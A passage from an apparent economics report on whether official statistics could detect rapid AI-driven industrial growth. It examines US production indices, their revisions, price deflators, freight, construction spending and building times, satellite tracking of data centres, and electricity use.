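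### Automation in the industries measured by hours

Estimating output from hours works well as long as output per hour changes slowly, but sudden automation would raise it quickly. If a gear factory cut its workers' hours by 20% and produced 30% more gears, an estimate based on the old output per hour would show its monthly output falling by 20%. The error would persist until somebody adjusted the output-per-hour estimate or the annual data arrived. Federal Reserve staff review these estimates during the year and sometimes override odd readings, but they would need other evidence that the factory had changed.

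In an evaluation of its own release, the Federal Reserve (2026) explains that its series for gears and power-transmission equipment relies on hours worked alone from 2022 onwards, because the American Gear Manufacturers Association stopped publishing its report. The series for ball and roller bearings relies on hours alone from 2017 onwards, for the same reason. Robots and machine tools contain many gears and bearings. Counts of these components would be cheap to collect and more useful for this purpose than many of the statistics that agencies already collect.

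Output per hour, an obvious measure of transformation, has the same weakness because the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the Federal Reserve's production index to estimate manufacturing productivity. Where the Federal Reserve has estimated an industry's production from hours worked, dividing that production by hours mostly returns the productivity its staff assumed. A recent quarterly productivity figure for such an industry is therefore weak evidence that AI has changed nothing.

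### Revisions

The first estimate for a month appears about 15 days after the month ends, when 78% of the source data are available. Later estimates change the monthly growth rate by 0.24 percentage points on average, and they agree with the first on whether output rose or fell about 85% of the time. Annual data bring larger corrections, which from 1994 to 2022 changed the annual growth rate by 0.9 points on average and 1.9 points at most.

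The annual revision in the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026) is a recent example. Before the revision, industrial output seemed to have shrunk modestly in 2023 and 2024 and then recovered in 2025. Adding census data for 2023 and 2024 removed the dip and lowered estimated growth in 2025 by half a percentage point. The revised figures put growth in business equipment output between December 2022 and October 2026 at 4.5%, less than half the earlier estimate. Anyone who had interpreted the 2025 upturn as an early effect of AI would have had to withdraw much of the claim. The figures for 2025 and 2026 will change again, because the index does not yet include comprehensive census data for those years.

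Errors of this size could obscure gradual change, such as AI adding half a point to annual growth. They matter little for detecting an industrial explosion, because no revision on record comes near the growth rates that Binder calculates.

### Idle capacity and new capacity

Factory output can rise quickly without any new factories. Capacity utilisation in American manufacturing was 77.1% (revised) in October 2026, compared with 85.5% at its late-1980s peak. Returning to that peak would raise output from the same plants by 11% (85.5 / 77.1 ≈ 1.11). A rise of about a tenth in a year or two could therefore be an ordinary boom.

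Growth in manufacturing capacity is a better test of whether factories are multiplying. The Federal Reserve estimates that capacity grew by about 0.5% a year from 2023 to 2026 and expects growth of 1% in 2026. Both rates are higher than in the period from 2008 to 2022, when capacity shrank, but lower than the average of about 2% since 1972. At 1% a year, capacity takes about 70 years to double, which is far too slow to suggest that factories are reproducing themselves.

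Capacity is harder to observe than output. The Federal Reserve estimates it partly from a Census Bureau survey of plant capacity, and partly from capital spending and physical data from other agencies. Managers may not know how much more a plant could make with better scheduling until they have tried it. If AI improved the use of existing machines, the data might at first show higher utilisation, and only later higher capacity. The estimates can also be revised when nothing in the factories has changed. Asianet Newsable's *US Industrial Production Declines 0.4 Percent Amid Utilities Downturn* (2026) gave the figure for manufacturing utilisation in October 2026 before the revision as 76.0%.

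### More output from the same number of chips

To measure chip output, statisticians estimate the value of American production from the unit counts and prices of individual products, then divide it by a price index that tracks each model's price over time. Suppose a factory makes the same number of chips and earns the same revenue two years in a row. If every existing model falls in price by 20%, and new models launched at higher prices keep revenue level, measured output rises by 25% (1 / 0.8 = 1.25).

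Cars are much easier to count and show a milder version of the same effect. The Federal Reserve publishes both the number of vehicles assembled and an index that weights each model by its price. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, assemblies rose from an annual rate of 10.35 million to 10.83 million, or 4.6%, while the index for motor vehicles rose by about 7.5%. A shift toward more expensive vehicles probably explains most of the gap, since output of medium and heavy trucks rose by about a fifth. The count is the better measure of how many vehicles left the plants, while the index better reflects the value of production at constant prices.

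Deflators can also push measured output down. In the first quarter of 2026, the official price index for computers rose at an annual rate of 13.9%, according to FRED's *Final Sales of Computers to Domestic Purchasers (chain-type price index)* (2026). If spending had grown at an annual rate of 10%, the quantity would have fallen by about 3.4% a year. Computer prices mostly fell for decades, so this difficulty is new. Demand for AI may be part of the cause, since AI chips need a lot of memory and only a few companies make it.

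Official figures may understate improvements in machinery, the opposite of the problem with chips. Hedonic adjustment uses a regression to estimate the value of a product's features. Atalay and colleagues found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics applied it to 36 of the 273 basic items in the consumer price index, but to only three narrow categories in the producer price index: computers, microprocessors and broadband access. None of these includes lathes or industrial robots. If AI helped engineers design much better machine tools that cost only slightly more, official figures could record part of the improvement as inflation.

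The same question applies to imports. In Liberty Street Economics (2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York blog, economists recalculated American import prices to adjust for quality. The published index rose by 13% between 1989 and 2018, while theirs fell by 8%. For the same spending, their index implies about 23% more imports than the published one does.

### Output in late 2026

The most detailed recent readings cover the year to September 2026. The Federal Reserve published them in October, before the annual revision. The doubling times in the table assume that each industry keeps growing at the same pace.

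| Industry | Share of index | Growth over the year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All manufacturing | 75.9% | 1.1% | 63 years |
| High-technology industries | 2.2% | 17.5% | 4.3 years |
| – Chips and electronic components | 1.5% | 19.9% | 3.8 years |
| – Communications equipment | 0.5% | 15.2% | 4.9 years |
| – Computers | 0.2% | 6.5% | 11 years |
| Machinery | 5.5% | 6.9% | 10 years |
| Electrical equipment and appliances | 2.3% | 5.4% | 13 years |
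| Fabricated metals | 6.3% | 3.3% | 21 years |
| Primary metals | 2.5% | 1.3% | 54 years |
| Motor vehicles and parts | 5.8% | −0.8% | – |

High-technology industries make up less than 3% of manufacturing but contributed about half a percentage point of its 1.1% growth. Machinery contributed about as much, and the rest of manufacturing was almost flat.

Demand for AI hardware is the most likely reason for the growth in chips and communications equipment. It probably also explains part of the growth in electrical equipment, a group that includes transformers, switchgear and household appliances. American output of appliances, furniture and carpets fell over the same year. In RTTNews' *U.S. Industrial Production Unexpectedly Drops 0.4% In October* (2026), Bernard Yaros of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics similarly attributed further gains in many durable-goods industries that month to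 the AI build-out and federal defence spending, though a rebound in car production drove the total. Military orders make it harder to attribute growth to AI. Output of defence and space equipment rose by nearly 20% between December 2022 and October 2026, about four times as much as that of business equipment.

Machinery output deserves the closest attention because its growth would be the better sign of an industrial explosion. It rose by 6.9% in the year to September 2026, but it had fallen in both 2023 and 2024. In the pre-revision figures, machinery output in the third quarter of 2026 had only just returned to its level at the end of 2022. The industry also makes cooling equipment, turbines and the tools that chip factories use, so the build-out probably explains some of its recovery too. By comparison, machinery output doubles within months in Binder's fastest-growth path.

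The total index is a worse guide than any of these components. It grew by 2.2% in the year to September, and utilities accounted for about half of that growth. Utility output then fell by 4.3% the next month, and such swings usually reflect the weather.

American production figures also miss much of the hardware that American companies buy, because a server assembled in Asia raises investment in the United States without raising American factory output. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) found in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, that net imports of computers and parts offset much of the gross investment in quarters when imports rose sharply. This is consistent with the small weight of computers in the production index. They conclude that the evidence up to July 2026 fits a build-out phase, and they treat rising chip production mainly as a sign that supply is catching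 up with demand.

### Steel, cement, machine tools and wafers

Steel and cement tonnages avoid most of these price problems, but neither material is specific to AI. China produces roughly half the world's supply of each, so a property slump there can hide a surge in new factories elsewhere. Cement output also reflects the building of foundations and roads more than activity inside plants. Steel tracks machinery better, especially when producers report the grades used in machines separately from those used in buildings.

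The number of wafers, the silicon discs on which manufacturers make chips, is a useful check on the high-technology index. If measured chip output doubled while the number of wafers stayed constant, the gain would have come from better designs, higher prices for new models or more working chips per wafer. If the number of wafers also doubled, the industry would have had to build a lot of new capacity or use a lot of idle capacity. A wafer count doesn't measure the complexity of the chips, however, and a wafer of advanced processors takes far more work and equipment than a wafer of simple sensors.

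Machine tools shape metal into parts, including parts for other machine tools, so they are close to the centre of the loop in which machines make more machines. Orders for them are a leading indicator, but associations usually report the value of orders rather than the number of machines. When Japan's builders report in yen, a weaker yen raises the value of foreign orders even if customers order the same number of machines. The US Census Bureau's monthly figures for machinery orders are not adjusted for inflation, so price increases can also raise them. Because a rise in the value of orders doesn't by itself show physical growth, it makes sense to check unit deliveries too.

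Physical series can also miss new industries, which matters for a technology that may create them. The Federal Reserve's *History of the Industrial Production Index* describes how researchers at the National Bureau of Economic Research found in the 1930s that the available counts had understated manufacturing growth because they missed new, rapidly expanding industries. A list drawn up today would include steel and cement but might well omit whatever component turned out to limit the production of humanoid robots.

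China's industrial statistics matter more for the world total than American ones. China's statistics bureau publishes real growth in industrial value added and the physical output of many products. The value-added figure covers only firms above a revenue threshold and depends on deflators that outsiders cannot easily check. The product counts are easier to compare with independent evidence, such as exports and satellite images. An industrial explosion that began in Chinese factories might not appear in the G.17 at all, except perhaps as a fall in American output as imports replaced domestic goods.

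### AI use inside factories

None of these output series shows whether AI did any of the work. Surveys of firms come closest to measuring this. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Soto and colleagues find that the share of firms using AI is rising and generally increases with firm size. The highest rates are in information and in professional and technical services, not in manufacturing. As in the British surveys, a firm whose sales office drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that uses AI to run its production line.

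The OECD compares industries on four measures: job advertisements for AI skills, AI patents, the share of tasks that AI could affect, and actual use of AI. Makers of computers and electronics, who gain most from supplying AI hardware, score highly on the first three but have not yet adopted AI widely, possibly because it is hard to connect to older automation systems. Makers of machinery and transport equipment rank in the middle, and food, textiles, wood and construction rank low.

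*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran et al., 2025) provides better evidence on productivity. It examines AI with industrial uses, using data on American manufacturers collected with the Census Bureau for 2017 and 2021. Plants that adopted it became less productive and less profitable at first. They held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people. Older businesses suffered most of the losses. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster if they survived.

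Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve, a dip followed by a rise. The explanation is plausible, since a factory that installs a new system has to rearrange its work and retrain its staff while still filling orders. The evidence for the rise is weaker than the evidence for the dip, because comparing survivors leaves out firms that adopted AI and failed. The data also predate current language models, which might be easier to install or might bring a new round of disruption. If the pattern still holds, flat productivity among recent adopters is a poor guide to their productivity in five years. The pattern also makes the problem with hours more serious, because an hours-based series would show a plant that sheds workers after adopting AI as producing less.

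Manufacturing's past productivity growth is a poor baseline. Atalay and colleagues found that total factor productivity in the sector grew by 1.2% a year from 1987 to 2009 and fell slightly from 2009 to 2023. Nearly all of the earlier growth came from computers and electronics, where the annual rate dropped from 7.4% in 1997–2009 to 0.8% afterwards. A return to 1% annual growth for manufacturing as a whole would look like a break with the recent past. If that growth came from electronics alone, it would more probably reflect a revival of chip-making, or a change in chip deflators, than the spread of AI through factories.

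Broader comparisons show no such break. Soto and colleagues sorted industries by their exposure to AI and placed manufacturing in the middle group. Output per hour has grown faster in the more exposed industries, but the differences in growth rates have been fairly steady over time, so they did not begin with current AI.

### Freight as a check on output

Factories cannot make heavy goods without moving heavy inputs, so freight offers a separate test of whether physical output is growing. The basic unit is the tonne-kilometre, one tonne carried for one kilometre. A tonne of steel in a finished machine may add several tonnes to freight totals, because ships carry the ore, trains carry the steel and lorries carry the parts. If reported output of machinery and metals doubled while freight stayed level, either production moved much closer to its suppliers or the output figures are wrong.

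In practice, freight volumes are only loosely linked to factory output, partly because companies change how much stock they hold. Suppose a retailer that normally keeps two months' worth of goods in stock decides to keep three. That year it receives thirteen months' worth of goods, 8% more than usual, although its customers buy no more than before. The next year deliveries drop back to twelve months' worth. A tariff announced in advance has a similar effect, because importers hurry to bring goods in before it starts and then order less. Port traffic can therefore surge and slump while factory output barely changes.

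The value of trade in AI hardware can rise sharply without a visible effect on freight tonnage, because an AI chip can cost as much as a car and fits in a small box. Data centres need heavy materials, but mostly once, during construction. If automated factories clustered around their suppliers, each tonne of output would also need fewer tonne-kilometres, so freight would lag behind production in the very case the indicator is supposed to detect. Raw materials would still have to arrive from mines, which makes shipments of ore and metals more informative than total freight.

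Each of the common freight series covers only part of the movement of goods. Port authorities count containers in twenty-foot equivalent units, and an empty container counts as much as a full one. Railways count carloads, but a decline in coal can lower the total while other traffic grows. Road freight indices use samples of hauliers or customers, so they can move when business shifts between firms. Agreement among bulk shipping, rail and road data would be much stronger evidence than a record at a single port.

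Delivery times show whether supply is keeping up. Purchasing managers report each month whether their suppliers have become faster or slower. A typical index adds the percentage who report slower deliveries to half the percentage who report no change, so a figure above 50 means that deliveries are slowing on balance. If 30% report slower deliveries and 60% no change, the index is 60. A rush of orders for data centres would raise the index. AI that made production more flexible would lower it, but so would a recession, so delivery times are informative only alongside output. An ordinary boom or a war tends to raise output and lengthen waits. Rising output with shorter waits would suggest that industry had become easier to expand.

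The Federal Reserve Bank of New York combines several such measures in its Global Supply Chain Pressure Index. It uses shipping and air freight costs and survey answers on delivery times, backlogs and stocks from several large economies, and tries to remove the effect of demand from each. The index is measured in standard deviations from its historical average, so 0 means average pressure and 1 means unusually high pressure. Adjusting for demand makes the index good at detecting blocked ports and closed factories, but a boom in orders for AI hardware should affect it less than it affects raw delivery times. A low reading means that goods are moving smoothly, which could happen at any level of output.

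### Driverless transport and automated warehouses

Freight volumes don't show how much of the work is automated. The most direct measure of automation is the share of all freight distance that lorries cover with nobody on board. Many published totals include test drives with a safety driver, which are evidence of progress in research but save no labour. Even a lorry with an empty cab may need people to load it, drive it through the city at either end and watch it remotely. Paid driving hours per thousand tonne-kilometres would capture all of this, and would fall only if automation replaced work.

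Driverless taxis are a useful early signal of what the technology can do on public roads, and California requires operators to report on their driving to state regulators. But taxis carry people, so growth in trips adds almost nothing to industrial capacity. Success in a few mapped cities is also only partial evidence that the technology can drive a forty-tonne lorry on a motorway in bad weather.

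Operators often announce cumulative miles, which rise every month even if the fleet drives no more than before. Miles per month are a better indicator, preferably reported with the number of vehicles and remote staff.

Items handled per hour of human work are a better measure of warehouse automation than the number of robots installed, which companies often report. A thousand carts that carry shelves to human pickers change the work much less than a thousand robotic arms that do the picking. A warehouse can also raise its items per hour by sending out fewer, larger orders, so comparisons should hold the mix of orders constant. Warehousing is a promising place to look for transformation because it is indoor physical work, keeps good records, and depends little on demand for AI. But a fully automated warehouse produces no goods, so it would contribute to an industrial explosion only by lowering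 costs and speeding up deliveries for the factories it serves.

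## Construction spending and building times

The industrial production index excludes construction. The main monthly measure of construction in the United States is the Census Bureau's value of construction put in place, which tracks spending. Spending data is useful for seeing where companies are building, but it is a poor measure of how quickly or efficiently they build.

### What the Census Bureau counts

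The series covers work done on building sites each month, regardless of when the project started or when the contractor is paid. According to the Census Bureau's *Definitions of Construction*, it includes materials, labour, architects' fees, contractors' profits, and interest and taxes during construction. It excludes land, repairs and most production machinery. For a car factory, the total includes the concrete platform under a stamping press but not the press. For a data centre, it includes the cooling system and the backup generators but not the racks and servers.

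The manufacturing category covers every building at a factory site, including offices and warehouses. Data centres are counted as office buildings, and by September 2026 they made up about two-thirds of private office construction. The 39.5% rise in that category over the year is therefore weak evidence about construction of ordinary offices.

The Census Bureau surveys the owners of projects rather than the builders, and adds data from regulators and other sources. Its paper *A Comparison of the Value of Construction Put in Place Series* checked the results for 1997 against a separate survey of construction firms. After adjustments, the two totals differed by less than 2%, but the firms' figure for private industrial buildings was 69% higher. Much of that gap probably arose because firms and Census analysts classified the same buildings differently. The totals are more reliable than the figures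 for individual categories, which include data centres and factories.

For some categories, the bureau spreads a project's total cost over time according to how construction progressed on past projects, instead of observing each month's work. If AI halved building times in one of these categories, the bureau would at first assign some of a building's cost to months after it had opened.

### The latest readings

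| Type of construction | Month in 2026 | Annual rate | Change over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | October | $105.2 billion | +94% |
| Power (private) | September | $171.7 billion | +12.1% |
| Manufacturing (private) | September | $167.2 billion | −17.9% |
| All construction | October | $2,215.7 billion | −1.1% |

The September figures come from the Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026), and the October ones from Business News This Week's *US Construction Spending Rebounds* (2026). The power category includes oil and gas pipelines as well as power stations and transmission lines.

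Growth in data-centre construction spending has accelerated sharply. The growth rate a year earlier was 18.4%, according to The Real Deal's *Data center spending surges as AI demand reshapes construction* (2026). At the present rate, spending would double in just over a year, about as fast as Binder expects a fully automated economy to grow. But data centres account for less than 5% of all construction spending, and the total fell.

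Anirban Basu, chief economist of the trade association Associated Builders and Contractors, calculates that nonresidential construction other than data centres and power fell by 3.7% over the year (Contractor, *Nonresidential Construction Spending Rose 0.7% in October*). In a build-out like this, one group of customers orders far more while the industry as a whole builds no more than before. The boom has also been uneven among contractors. In June, the 13% of the association's members with data-centre contracts had 11 months of work waiting, compared with 8.5 months for the rest.

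### Revisions and prices

The Census Bureau publishes its first estimate of construction spending about a month after the month it covers. The first revision changes the level of total spending by 0.65% on average, which is large compared with the usual monthly change. According to RTTNews' *U.S. Construction Spending Unexpectedly Pulls Back Sharply In September* (2026), the bureau raised its estimate of growth in August 2026 from 0.9% to 2.0%. It also reduced its estimate of September's fall from 1.9% to 1.2%. The bureau warns that a trend in a single category may take as long as eight months to establish.

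Later revisions can be much larger. The Census Bureau's *Value of Construction Put in Place* (2026), which covers January 2026, listed September 2025 spending at $140.6 billion for private power construction and $214.3 billion for factories. The release for September 2026 revised those figures to $153.1 billion and $203.7 billion. Comparing the latest power figure with the earlier figure for September 2025 would show growth of 22% instead of 12%.

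Even the reported date of a spending peak can change. Basu dates the record for private nonresidential construction spending to December 2023 in Contractor's *Nonresidential Construction Spending Flat in January* (2026), but to April 2025 in EC&M's *June Nonresidential Construction Spending Up on Strength of Data Centers* (2026). Revisions between the two releases probably explain the difference.

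None of these figures is adjusted for inflation. If construction prices rose by 3% over the year, the 1.1% fall in total spending means the amount of building fell by about 4%. Zarenski (2026), in *Construction Briefs Jan 2026*, calculates that the volume of American construction had been falling for two years and expects a further fall in 2026. He adds that productivity declines whenever construction jobs grow faster than volume.

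Spending on data centres is particularly hard to adjust for inflation. Data-centre projects compete with one another for the same electricians, transformers and cooling equipment, so their costs may rise faster than those of other buildings. If data-centre prices had risen by 10% over the year, the quantity built would have increased by 76% rather than 94%.

Spending also lags behind decisions to build. According to *Construction Briefs Dec 2026* (Zarenski, 2026), only about 20% of a year's spending on nonresidential buildings comes from projects that started that year. About 50% comes from the previous year's projects and 30% from older ones. Even if companies started no more data centres, spending on them would stay high for many months.

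### Buildings and the chips inside them

Most of the cost of an AI data centre is computing equipment. News reports often measure construction by the hundreds of billions of dollars that the large technology companies will spend on capital goods in 2026, which overstates it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centres assumes a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power capacity, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. On that basis, $100 billion of capital spending on AI data centres pays for about $32 billion of construction. If chips became more expensive, capital spending could rise a lot without any increase in construction.

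The split can also be used to convert construction spending to capacity. At $12 billion per gigawatt, the October rate of $105.2 billion would pay for nearly 9 gigawatts a year, and the equipment to fill those buildings would cost another $228 billion. The conversion is rough because Epoch's construction figure includes land while the Census figure doesn't, and because not all data centres are for AI.

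Company accounts also differ from construction statistics in what they cover. They include sites abroad and, in Amazon's case, retail warehouses. If a company rents a data centre from a developer, the building may appear only in the developer's accounts. The Census series avoids these problems because it covers all projects in the United States, whoever owns them. Capital spending is still useful for measuring demand for AI, but it isn't evidence that AI has made anything easier to build.

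### The factory boom after 2022

The recent boom in US factory construction had little to do with AI. In August 2022 the United States adopted the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidised chip plants, and the Inflation Reduction Act, which offered tax credits for making batteries, solar panels and similar equipment. Spending on factory construction roughly tripled between early 2021 and mid-2024, which implies a doubling time of a little over two years.

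The subsidies explain the boom in factory construction much better than AI does. Chip and electronics plants, which the CHIPS Act subsidised, led the rise and then the fall. By January 2026, construction of these plants had dropped by nearly 40% in 18 months, which Basu attributes to the completion of large CHIPS Act projects. The subsidies were not the only cause, since the increase began before the two laws and construction prices were also rising quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three months after the laws, so a chart of factory construction that marked only this date would have looked like good evidence that AI was transforming industry.

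The timing of the decline is also evidence against AI as the main cause of the boom. Factory construction kept falling in 2025 and 2026 while spending on data centres soared, and by October 2026 factory construction was at its lowest since December 2022. If demand for AI had driven the boom, the boom should have strengthened in those years. Spending on factory buildings had tripled, but this did not bring a surge in production. Federal Reserve figures show that manufacturing capacity grew by only about 0.5% a year from 2023 to 2026.

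### Why building time is a better sign

Suppose that developers start ten identical data centres every January, and that each costs $1 billion and takes two years to build. Twenty are always under way, and spending is $10 billion a year. Then builders learn to finish in one year. Spending rises to $15 billion that year, because the previous year's projects are still under way, and then returns to $10 billion. Construction has become twice as fast, but the spending figures show only a single high year, which looks like an ordinary boom. If faster building also cut costs, spending would end up lower than before.

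Building time measures the change directly. It should cover the period from groundbreaking to first output, such as the first car, chip or computing work. Building time also affects how fast an automated economy can grow, as the calculations with construction lags showed. It could detect the stage that Davidson and Hadshar expect first, in which AI directs human workers, because better scheduling could reduce the time crews spend waiting for materials or for one another, even without robots on the site.

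Permitting time needs to be measured separately from construction time, because it depends more on officials and laws than on construction methods. Builders also look for ways around permitting. TechSpot reports that the AI company xAI installed gas turbines for its Colossus 2 data centre near Memphis, Tennessee, across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. A measure that combined the two would count any time saved this way as faster construction.

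The building time reported for a single factory can vary greatly with the start and end points chosen. Sources give both 168 days and eight months for Tesla's plant in Shanghai. These may describe the same period, since 168 working days is nearly eight months, but neither figure includes the time to first output. Tesla broke ground in January 2019, made trial cars by October and delivered the first cars, to its own employees, at the end of December. By the definition above, the building time was about nine months, or nearly twelve if only delivered cars count.

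The first Colossus data centre, also in Memphis, is even harder to compare because xAI used an existing factory building. xAI says that it built the site in 122 days. It installed and connected about 100,000 chips quickly, but that is only the last part of an ordinary data-centre project.

Building times for chip plants can differ widely between countries that use the same technology. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, about three and a half years later. Comparable plants in Taiwan usually take around two years or less. Taiwanese contractors have built many such plants one after another, whereas TSMC had to find and train much of its American workforce. American builders could therefore cut a year or more from their times without AI, by catching up with existing practice.

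### Satellite tracking of data centres

Few owners publish comparable dates for their projects, but analysts can get many of them from satellite images. Epoch AI's database combines these images with permits and company statements. Free images arrive about every three days, weather permitting, and are sharp enough to show when crews clear the land and when a building gets its roof. Analysts buy more detailed images to find cooling units, generators and electrical substations.

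To gauge capacity, Epoch's analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate how much heat they could remove. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so cooling capacity indicates how much power the computers could draw. At a Google site in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed on the site's permit implies almost exactly the same capacity.

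Other estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computing power capacity to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 1 gigawatt could plausibly have 0.7 or 1.4. Its analysts once misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Estimating capacity from cooling equipment doesn't work for Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious cooling fans outside.

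For each large American site, Epoch AI records the start of construction, the first operation and the date when total power reaches 1 gigawatt. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation. However, the date of first operation is often partly an assumption. Satellite images don't show engineers installing servers, so by default Epoch adds 150 days to the date the roof is complete. It uses a later date if cooling or power is still missing. AI could plausibly speed up this indoor work, but if AI or robots cut it to 75 days, the estimates would not change unless a company or a document revealed the earlier date.

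The sample is also a poor baseline for measuring change. In December 2026 it covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. It mostly includes American sites that opened in 2024 or later, along with sites under construction that are likely to be finished. Outsiders may also find the work hard to repeat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its general method but not detailed instructions for interpreting the images.

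Some evidence suggests that data centres are being built faster. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), which uses weekly satellite images of 138 projects, estimates that building times have fallen by five months for projects that break ground. The figure excludes projects that never get permission or power, and because SynMax sells this kind of forecast, independent confirmation would be useful. Repeated designs, factory-made sections and customers who pay extra for speed could easily explain the reduction without AI. The same reduction in hospitals and bridges would be stronger evidence of AI's effect, because their owners are usually less willing to pay for speed.

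### Fifty years of poor productivity

A change in how people build could also show up in output per worker. Goolsbee and Syverson (2022), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, found that value added per worker in construction was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. In manufacturing, output per worker rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020.

The measured decline in construction productivity depends heavily on the price index used to adjust for inflation. Until 1969, construction prices rose at almost the same rate as prices in the whole economy. From 1970 they rose by 5.47% a year, compared with 3.37% for the economy, a gap that compounds to a factor of about 2.7 over fifty years. When Goolsbee and Syverson use the economy-wide index instead, the decline disappears and construction productivity grows nearly as fast as productivity in the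 rest of the economy.

The construction index could still be right, because builders who become less productive have to charge more for the same building. Goolsbee and Syverson found little support for other explanations. The cost of materials rose about as fast as prices in general, construction pay rose only slightly faster than pay across the economy, and profit margins barely changed. The two main remaining possibilities are that productivity really fell or that the index counts improvements in buildings as inflation.

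Counting houses built per employee measures productivity without relying on the price index. Builders completed an average of 2.63 single-family houses per employee a year in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. Houses got bigger, so floor area per employee rose, but only by about 0.5% a year. Labour productivity in the whole economy grew by 2.0% a year over the same period. Floor area doesn't reflect better insulation and wiring, but quality would have to improve by a very large amount to close that gap. Homes are also only one part of construction.

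Construction productivity looks less bad when measured with better price data. ENR's *Productivity Gains Found in New Data* reports that economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics built a separate index for each of several types of construction and found gains in some of them. Goldman Sachs' *Why Has Productivity in the US Construction Industry Stagnated* estimates that, after correcting for measurement errors, output per worker fell by 0.3% a year from 1990 to 2024, rather than 1.0%. One error it lists is using house prices to deflate spending on offices and other nonresidential buildings.

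Garcia and Molloy (2023, *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction*) tried to measure the quality improvements that the index misses. According to Yeh (2025, *Five Decades of Decline*), their estimates add at most 0.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth. That would make productivity roughly flat. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether construction productivity has stagnated or declined, since none of these corrections brings it close to manufacturing's.

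Yeh also argues that counting undocumented workers and subcontractors properly would make the measured decline in productivity steeper. This holds only if their share of the workforce has grown, because a constant undercount changes the level of productivity but not its trend.

How much AI could raise construction productivity depends on why it stagnated. D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2026), in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated*, found that homes built per worker were flat from 1900 to 1940, rose rapidly until 1970 and then fell sharply. They blame local land-use rules, which keep projects small and give small firms little reason to invest in better methods. Consistent with this, Garcia and Molloy found that productivity fell most where housing supply was tightly constrained, especially in places with long permitting times. If regulation is the main obstacle, even AI that is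 very good at planning building sites might raise productivity only a little. Reforming planning law could raise productivity without any AI.

### What would be new

A fall in the typical building time would be more informative than a single record, since Tesla already went from bare ground to trial cars in nine months in 2019. To indicate AI-driven change, American chip plants would have to be built clearly faster than Taiwanese ones. For data centres, a typical time of well under a year from bare ground to first operation would be below the range that GlobeSt reports. The most convincing change would be a halving of typical times for several kinds of building at once, including some unrelated to AI. The Census Bureau already publishes average times from start to completion for new houses, which could serve as one comparison.

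Even steady growth of 2% a year in output per worker would break with the past fifty years. Over a decade, it would raise the floor area built per worker by 22%, compared with 5% at the recent rate. But the post-war boom shows that construction can improve a lot without AI. Doubling floor area per worker in ten years would take growth of about 7% a year, which would be hard to explain by ordinary reforms. Growth should be measured from the previous peak, because output per worker fell sharply in the 2008 recession and the recovery alone produced several years of rapid growth.

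The two measures work best together because developers can pay to build faster. A site that runs three shifts instead of one may open much sooner but use more hours of labour. If building times and hours of work per square metre both fell, with the same quality and no extra work moved to factories, builders would have become more productive. Attributing the improvement to AI would still require comparing sites that used it with similar sites that did not.

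## Energy and electricity

A finished factory or data centre needs energy for everything it does, and a meter usually records how much it uses. Energy use is one of the few indicators that are physical, hard to falsify and relevant to nearly every industry.

Metered electricity data is not always public, though. Spencer and Singh (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a report for the International Energy Agency (IEA), find that open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity use. To estimate how much electricity Amazon's data centres consume, the IEA had to start from figures on their water demand.

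### Four measures

Primary energy is the energy in fuel, wind or sunlight before it is converted. The world uses roughly 600 to 650 exajoules a year, depending on the accounting method. A coal-fired power station turns only about a third of its fuel's energy into electricity, so replacing it with wind turbines can reduce primary energy use without changing the electricity supply.

Electricity generation is what power stations produce over a period, usually expressed in terawatt-hours (TWh). The world generated 32,402 TWh in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026), a summary of the IEA's annual World Energy Outlook. Consumption was lower, at 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026). Part of the difference is electricity lost in power lines or used by power stations.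 Comparing consumption in one year with generation in the next would therefore show growth of about 13% even if neither had changed.

Peak load is the highest demand at any moment, and installed capacity is the most that all power stations could supply at once. Both are rates, measured in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt sustained for a year is 8.76 TWh. A world peak load would mean little, because most national grids are not connected to one another.

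China uses roughly 10,000 TWh of electricity a year and the United States a little over 4,000. In the summer of 2025, Chinese demand peaked at about 1,500 GW and American demand at about 760 GW. By the end of that year, China had about 3,900 GW of generating capacity and the United States about 1,300 GW. China's capacity is far above its peak demand partly because it has built so many solar panels, which produce nothing at night. The IEA expects Chinese consumption to grow by 5.5% in 2026, after 5.2% in 2025, and American consumption to grow by close to 2%. At those rates, Chinese consumption would double in about 13 years and American consumption in about 35.

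### How energy use misleads

When efficiency improves, growth in energy use understates growth in output. If a factory doubles its output and cuts the energy it needs per unit of output by 20%, its energy use rises by only 60%.

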